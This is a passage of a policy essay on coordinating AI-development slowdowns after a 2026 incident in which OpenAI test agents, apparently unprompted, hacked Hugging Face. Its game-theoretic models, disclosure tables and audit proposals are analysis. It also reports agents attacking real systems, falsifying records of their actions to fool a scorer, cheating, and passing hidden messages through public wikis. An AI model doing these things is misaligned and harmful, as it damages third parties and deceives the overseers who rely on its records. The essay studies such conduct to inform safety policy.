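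The Hugging Face incident was different because the companies involved responded to one another in public. The victim announced the break-in, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. Anthropic cited OpenAI's disclosure when it revealed its own incidents, and it urged other laboratories to check their records. By the end of July, each company could be sure that the others knew what had happened and knew that it knew.

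This incident mattered more than earlier ones, and publicity alone doesn't explain why. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its software to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful attacks. The story made front pages, but the urgency was gone within a month. An attack on nine Mexican government agencies, in which AI did about three quarters of the work, drew little attention even though the thieves took hundreds of millions of records. According to the essay, the July incidents may have drawn more attention partly because the laboratories insisted that the incidents were important. A simpler difference is that people directed the earlier attacks, while nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

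After July 21, the accident was common knowledge, but its explanation still was not. Many people thought the agents had wanted to steal the answers to their test, a mistake Platformer admits it repeated. For five weeks, the companies did not all have the same facts about the accident.

### Is the evidence self-serving?

A laboratory that publishes a frightening test result may be advertising its model or trying to slow its rivals. An accident is harder to dismiss this way, because the victim can confirm it and the company responsible suffers from it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. The blog post *Highlights From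 The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that a company wouldn't invent an incident that forced it to stop training. Its writer promises to admit the mistake if OpenAI turns out to have needed the break for other reasons.

Victims also have interests that can affect how they describe an accident. Hugging Face benefits when developers release models that anyone can download, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, promoted accounts of a downloadable Chinese model heroically resisting the attack. According to the same post, that model only analyzed the break-in afterward and failed to identify the attacker. Investors also complained that talk of a slowdown was an attempt at regulatory capture. So people who accept that an accident happened can still distrust those who draw lessons from it.

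Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. When he resigned, he wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Giving up the shares makes his warning credible, because someone who only wanted to promote Anthropic would have had good reason to stay.

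Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Both still worked at Anthropic, so they had more to lose than Coxon by speaking out.

Coxon's post was evidence of what insiders believe, but it contained no new test or incident that an outsider could examine. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) took the warnings seriously but called them impossible to validate. If Coxon is right that his colleagues voice their fears only in private, many may not have known how widely those fears were shared, and his post helped make them common knowledge.

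The Anthropic researcher's resignation didn't give rivals a reason to expect restraint. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes his argument that researchers can see the danger but continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. A rival that believes this learns that Anthropic's staff are frightened but likely to keep going.

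### One accident, several readings

*Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that the economist Tyler Cowen took comfort from how little damage the agents had done. It compares Cowen's reasoning to deciding that cancer isn't serious because the first symptom is a mild cough. It also quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models any training in safe behavior. If so, the incident couldn't show that such training fails, and Shlegeris worried that people who claimed it did would look foolish later.

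OpenAI's later findings partly support the view that missing safeguards were to blame. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure. This is more reassuring about the products on sale than about development, because laboratories have to test new models before they know which safeguards they need.

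On July 30, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models' alignment. On August 31, it said they reflected both. The models had explained away signs that they were attacking real systems and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

In the two-developer game, suppose a laboratory has an alarming private result and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its rival has seen similar evidence. It also thinks that a rival with such evidence would take it seriously 70 percent of the time, and would otherwise race. Its confidence in the rival's restraint is then at most 49 percent, which is enough for restraint only if the danger is above about 0.34. If the evidence is instead a public accident, the laboratory knows that the rival has seen it and doubts only how the rival interpreted it, so its confidence rises to 70 percent.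 Restraint is then possible at any danger above about 0.26, but still not at 0.25.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that dismissing the incident as one company's failure would be easy but mistaken, because similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wrote that every frontier AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it. About two weeks earlier, Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, had said the same.

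If every company accepted Amodei's reading that all laboratories share this weakness, none could treat the accident as proof that it was the safer developer and should get ahead. There is some evidence for his reading. Platformer cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. But Amodei can commit only Anthropic to this view, and it is a convenient one for a laboratory that has just disclosed three incidents of its own.

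### Do disasters lead to regulation?

The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a "focusing event" in his 1997 book *After Disaster*. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. This shared timing makes it a likely source of common knowledge. Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and argued that they can push a problem up the political agenda, especially when organized groups are ready to use them. But this doesn't guarantee a new law.

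Later research gives more reason for doubt. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, followed 85 countries over eight years. Countries with more frequent or more severe natural disasters were generally no more likely to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. This held after they allowed for income, the type of disaster and the initial quality of the policies.

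This is a reason not to assume that a worse AI accident would bring better regulation. But floods and earthquakes are familiar, so a government learns little from another one. The July incident was more surprising. A few disasters may also have led to large changes without much affecting an average over 85 countries.

The international response to nuclear accidents has depended heavily on the circumstances. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to stricter rules in the United States but no treaty. After Chernobyl spread radioactive fallout across Europe in April 1986, governments adopted two international conventions within five months, one on notifying other countries of accidents and one on providing help after them. The harm had crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to draft the texts. The damage from the Hugging Face incident fell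 mostly on American companies, and no comparable agency for AI was ready to act.

### Warnings that never come, or come too often

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it in time. A visible disaster would probably come from a much weaker system, and people might respond to the wrong problem. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, governments might not take any measures against superintelligence.

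The July agents' behavior provides some support for this argument. They looked into ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. A more capable group hiding from people might leave no accident to investigate.

Warnings can also become routine. When Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company, Willison (2026) introduced the news with "Stop me if you've heard this one before". The company that ran the test told Reuters that it was the same set-up error Anthropic had already disclosed and that the model hadn't escaped from anything, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Willison also reported that outside researchers later found another message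 board, which OpenAI agents had used for weeks to exchange thousands of messages through public wikis.

Getting used to such news can be rational. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that one such incident in five does serious damage or that only one in a hundred does. After ten incidents that did little damage, they should give the more dangerous possibility a probability of only about 11 percent. But this calculation assumes that all the incidents are alike. Each new one may involve a more capable model than the last, and mild incidents with weaker models are poor evidence of how much damage a stronger one would do.

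The usual reply is that the effects of repeated incidents add up. Martin attributes the alarm in September partly to a cumulative effect, as more scientists gave warnings and more people saw for themselves what AI could do. In the two-developer game, if each public incident has a 40 percent chance of convincing a doubtful rival, a developer can be 40 percent confident that its rival is convinced after one incident and 78 percent confident after three. When the danger is 0.25, 78 percent confidence is enough for restraint.

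Repeated incidents can persuade a rival only if each one gives it a new reason to change its mind. The Anthropic and Meta incidents involved the same testing company, so a skeptic could blame both on one contractor's mistake. Someone who has dismissed two incidents is also more likely to dismiss a third. Nohrstedt and colleagues found no general link between the frequency of natural disasters and reform.

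The effects of accidents can also accumulate when one accident leads to institutions that become more useful after a later one. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. After Chernobyl, operators around the world set up a similar association. The safety reviews and outside investigations that began in the summer of 2026 could likewise become more useful after a later AI accident, even if the first one produced no agreement.

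### The accident, the resignation and the speed of progress

Some changes came too early for the accident to have caused them. On June 4 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It had disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors. So the speed of progress was enough to make one company ask for coordination. The employees' petition in July may also have begun before the accident, since it came out with more than a thousand signatures about a week after OpenAI's disclosure.

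The accident's effect is clearest in the two days after that disclosure. Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, and it says the events at OpenAI prompted the review. It later paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic's records had contained evidence of its own break-ins since April, but that evidence had not prompted any of these steps.

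OpenAI's slowdown had more than one cause. Altman called the accident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said in late July that it had forced the company to pause training. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the attack, might have a critical level of hacking ability. That month, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Altman had described the first pause more than a week before the finding about Astra, so the accident probably caused that pause, while the finding helps explain why the restrictions lasted.

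The finding about Astra also came from inside a laboratory, and it affected development because OpenAI's safety policy had committed the company to pausing if a model reached the critical level. A public commitment like this can make private evidence more useful to rivals, as long as they expect the company to keep its commitment. Anthropic weakened its own pause commitment in February, which is a reason to doubt that companies will keep them.

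The causes are hardest to separate in Amodei's essay, because his two reasons for slowing down, the accident and the speed of progress, are each much weaker without the other. The accident did little damage and was alarming mainly because much more capable agents might be only months away.

Coxon resigned four days before Amodei's essay appeared, and Amodei didn't list the resignation as a reason. The resignation did bring a much larger audience to the subject, and Fortune (2026) called Coxon's message the first AI warning to go truly mainstream. The resignation may have affected when Amodei published, but Anthropic had already said on August 31 that it would explain within weeks how it planned to contribute to coordinated pacing.

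## How should evidence of danger be released?

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and took some of METR's staff months to produce. The main result, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

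Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding alongside the calls for restraint. The finding gave a rival that feared self-improving AI new reason to fear it, but also showed that AI is useful for building better AI and that Anthropic was good at using it. Anthropic had never promised a specific pace, so it had broken no promise, but the news gave rivals little reason to expect it to hold back. Anyone who releases such evidence has to decide how much to reveal about danger, capability and compliance, because each affects a race differently.

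### What should be public?

| Choice | Result in its favor | When it backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Publish how dangerous racing is | Developers that are already racing can't lose from the news, and may stop | The news is reassuring and ends existing restraint |
| Publish who is ahead | Emery-Xu and colleagues find this safer than secrecy unless small leads decide the race | Small leads do decide it, or the news makes the prize look bigger |
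| Publish who is complying | Developers can hold back with more confidence in each other | It shows that a rival is racing |
| Tell all developers at once | If only one developer knows the danger and the other knows this, both may race | The details help attackers |
| Set up verification before publishing | Developers have a safer way to act on the news | The danger grows while they wait |
| Attach a commitment | Bare promises reveal little | Developers avoid tests that might bind them |

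Publishers can sometimes release evidence of danger without releasing information about capability. In the earlier example, restraint collapsed when news of a danger of 0.3 also raised a lone racer's prize to 14. If the publisher leaves out whatever would help a rival build the system, and the prize therefore looks like 12, racing alone is worth 5.4. Mutual restraint is worth 6, so it can survive. Anthropic said its redactions were similarly meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, but they couldn't hide the main result, which was itself news about capability.

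The publisher must also choose between an exact figure and a simple verdict. Suppose a panel will find that the danger is either 0.25 or 0.45, with equal probability, and each developer thinks its rival is 50 percent likely to hold back. If the panel publishes the figure, the developers hold back at 0.45, where they need to be 31 percent confident that their rival will do the same, but race at 0.25, where they need to be 75 percent confident. If the panel announces only that the danger is above 0.2, the developers act on the average of 0.35, where they need to be 46 percent confident, so they hold back in both cases.

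Inostroza and Pavan studied this kind of choice in *Adversarial Coordination and Public Information Design* (2025), assuming that players settle on the equilibrium the publisher likes least. They show that the best policy leads everyone to take the same action without revealing the exact state of the world, and that under some conditions this policy is a pass-or-fail test. A pass-or-fail verdict, like the partial alarm described earlier, loses its advantage if the developers can find out the exact figure.

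As the example of the maven showed, however, no wording can guarantee restraint in the two-developer game. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) shows that information alone can guarantee cooperation only if the players can be put in some order, possibly a random one, in which each would cooperate even if only those before it did. Neither developer would cooperate alone, so no such order exists. To guarantee restraint, they therefore need arrangements that change what happens to a developer that holds back.

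### Embedded evaluators

A company that wants to remove its rivals' doubts can't publish everything it knows. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outsiders deep access and lets them publish conclusions. In October, six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

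In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with four organizations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators are useful to rivals because they can compare what a company publishes with what it believes. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. An evaluator's agreement with a company is also more believable if the evaluator contradicts the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's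 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can end METR's access. This is a persuasive case that METR isn't a meaningful check, since METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything. But a rival mainly needs to know whether METR would report a broken promise.

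Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be restraining or racing, and an honest evaluator would clear a racing developer one time in five. A clean report then raises the rival's confidence that the developer is restraining to 83 percent. If the rival also suspects there is a 30 percent chance that the evaluator would clear anyone, its confidence rises to only 69 percent, which is too low for restraint at q = 0.25. METR's public disagreement in November should reduce that suspicion in the United States, but a Chinese developer may still see little reason to trust an American nonprofit.

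The redactions are a bigger problem. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment of it. METR now has agreements with both companies, so if they allowed it, it might be able to confirm to each that the other was keeping a promise, without passing on secrets.

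### Verified disclosure of computing power

An evaluator can check a promise to slow down only if the promise says what to measure. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose measuring how each company uses its computing power:

1. The company logs every job, with the type of work, the user and the chip-hours, and converts different chips to a common unit.
2. AI and human reviewers classify each job by whether it helps make models more capable.
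3. The company publishes the share of computing power that goes to each purpose, and an independent auditor verifies the figures.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities research and 19 percent on serving customers. To slow down, it cuts capabilities research to 19 percent and raises the customers' share to 51 percent. Its chips still earn money, so this costs less than leaving them idle. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They doubt a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to prepare a more durable agreement.

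Publishing how a company divides its computing power doesn't show the total, so it reveals less about who is ahead than publishing test scores would. But a company that cut the share for capabilities research from 64 to 15 percent could still do more capabilities research than before if its total computing power grew more than fourfold, so an agreement would have to limit the total as well.

Classification is difficult too, because some safety research also makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean count any work with that effect as capabilities research, but concede many edge cases. A company might also hide chips from the log. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) warns that algorithmic research is hard to monitor, and that better algorithms make any computing power outside an agreement more useful over time. Even an accurate log would therefore become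 weaker evidence of restraint as algorithms improved.

### Promises that depend on the rival

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange.

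In a conditional commitment, each developer promises to hold back if the other verifiably does, and to race otherwise. Taken literally, two such promises could leave both developers racing while each waits for the other. The promises need a trigger, such as an auditor who announces a date for both to start holding back once both have signed and opened their records.

At q = 0.25, with perfect verification, a developer that signs gets 6 if its rival complies. If the rival races, the developer sees this and races too, so it gets 0.5 instead of the −2.5 it would get by restraining alone. A developer that races gets 0.5 whatever its rival has promised, because a rival that signed will race as well. Signing is therefore never worse than racing, and a developer can sign without confidence in its rival. This holds even at q = 0.1, where signing can yield 6 and mutual racing yields 2.6. At that level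 of danger, though, each developer would race if it could do so unnoticed, so the verification has to continue.

Now suppose the auditor misses a racing developer with probability m. At q = 0.25:

- complying is worth 6 against a rival that complies and 0.5 − 3m against one that cheats;
- cheating is worth 0.5 + 4.5m against a rival that complies and 0.5 against another cheat.

A developer does best to comply if it thinks the probability that its rival will comply is at least 3m/(5.5 − 1.5m).

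| Cheating the auditor misses | Confidence needed, q = 0.25 | Confidence needed, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| All | 0.75 | no confidence is enough |

Even a mediocre auditor helps a great deal. False accusations may do more damage than missed cheats, because each one can start a race between developers that were both complying. If the auditor reports on both developers every three months and wrongly accuses a compliant one 5 percent of the time, the agreement has a 29 percent chance of lasting three years. Requiring a second, independent check before anyone responds raises that to 94 percent. The second check would also raise the share of cheats missed from 20 to 36 percent, but the confidence needed at q = 0.25 would still be only 0.22.

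How fast the auditor should report depends on whether developers can restart. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm fears that its rival may never stop. Faster detection of a stop makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival soon finds out and follows. But it also tempts a firm that has agreed to stop on a set date to wait until it sees whether the other has stopped.

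In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. One unit of time is the average time racing takes to end in disaster. If firms take more than about 2.3 units on average to notice a stop, they can still stop together on an agreed date. If they take between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race until disaster. Below 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Better monitoring can therefore do harm if it cuts the average delay to below 2.3 units but not below 0.6.

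Prompt reports are safer if developers can speed up again, as they can in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Fudenberg and Koh assume in that paper that rivals see a new model only when its developer deploys it. At intermediate risk, firms can sustain a slower pace only if the delay between developing and deploying a model is short enough. In a case with constant risk, their formula implies that raising the risk by half makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. At low risk, no amount of transparency is enough to sustain the slower pace. Their analysis supports frequent reports on internal models and gives reason to worry about OpenAI's right to request publication delays.

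### Agreements made before the finding

Developers can also agree on how to respond to test results before they see them. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pause certain work. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work too. They would resume only after someone has analyzed the danger and put adequate safeguards in place.

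Such an agreement could attract developers that disagree about the danger today. A developer that puts the probability of danger at 0.1 gives up nothing unless a model fails the tests. Signing early could also make agreement easier, because nobody yet knows whose model will fail. Developers likewise share benefits more easily before they know who will win. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls creating this option "building the brakes".

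The agreement should name who decides whether a model has failed, as well as the threshold for failure. If a factor of two had been the trigger for an industry-wide pause in August, every company would have had billions of dollars at stake in whether the measurement was 1.97 or 2. The agreement should perhaps also require smaller steps as the measurement approaches the limit.

A company can also avoid a pause by not looking for dangerous capabilities, or by choosing a lenient auditor. *Response to Coordinated Pausing* predicts that auditors would compete for clients by lowering their standards, and that an auditor who ordered a pause could face expensive lawsuits over lost profits. Making tests compulsory and not letting each company choose its own auditor would reduce both problems, but would probably require a law.

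### Should one company stop alone?

In late 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters think companies and countries that recognize the danger should stop even if their rivals don't, and that worried employees should quit and warn the public. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alexander's reasoning. Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it will probably fail. In that case, survival may depend on Plan C, in which the companies most concerned about safety stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe, but they would have no lead if they had already stopped.

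The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argues that safety measures are expensive and that only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. He thinks that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he has less reason than Alexander to want a pause.

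Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a more limited plan, which he says Alexander's arguments don't defeat. A company would stop training frontier models, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them. It would resume training if other companies didn't follow.

The two-developer game shows why the difference matters. When both developers race at q = 0.25, each gets 0.5. A developer that stops for good gets 6 if its rival follows and −2.5 if not, so stopping beats racing only if the rival is more than 35 percent likely to follow. If a short pause reduces its payoff by only a tenth as much when the rival keeps racing, that threshold falls to about 5 percent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a similar example, in which a leader slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing.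 Even though the rival never slows, the leader earns only 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. A short pause could reduce a developer's payoff far more in a race where small leads are decisive.

Irving also rejects the idea that a conditional agreement is always easier to get than a pause by one company. An agreement commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and he doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence. This is a serious objection to the conditional commitment above, which appeals only to managers who trust the reasoning and the audit. Irving's plan only partly avoids the problem, because a company can start without its rivals but must eventually decide whether they have followed.

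Mowshowitz calls Alexander's point about preparing for failure his strongest, but thinks most actions that help Plan A also help Plan C. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to improve the chances of both, though he isn't sure. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it amounts to a nationalist race, because each side thinks it is the good one and must get ahead. He wants people to act in ways that would still be good if everyone did the same. The attitude he describes is dangerous in Tan's model, where two rivals that each trust their own AI more may both hurry to deploy it.

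Alexander replied that his first choice had always been a mutual pause that included governments, and his second a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him accepting that those companies might fail to agree. He and his critics therefore disagree less about the goal than about what a worried company should do without an agreement. Buterin is right that Plan C gives rivals a reason to keep racing, but they may race anyway, so his point doesn't prove that a company should stop for good.

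In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI improves itself, and says Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. He hopes competitors will copy Anthropic's safety practices in a "race to the top", which he says works best when Anthropic leads. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company racing to stay in front also makes others race.

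Anthropic or OpenAI could test Irving's idea without waiting for a law. Either could cut its capabilities research to a published share of its computing power for three months, have an auditor verify this, and announce in advance what its rivals would have to do for the cut to continue.
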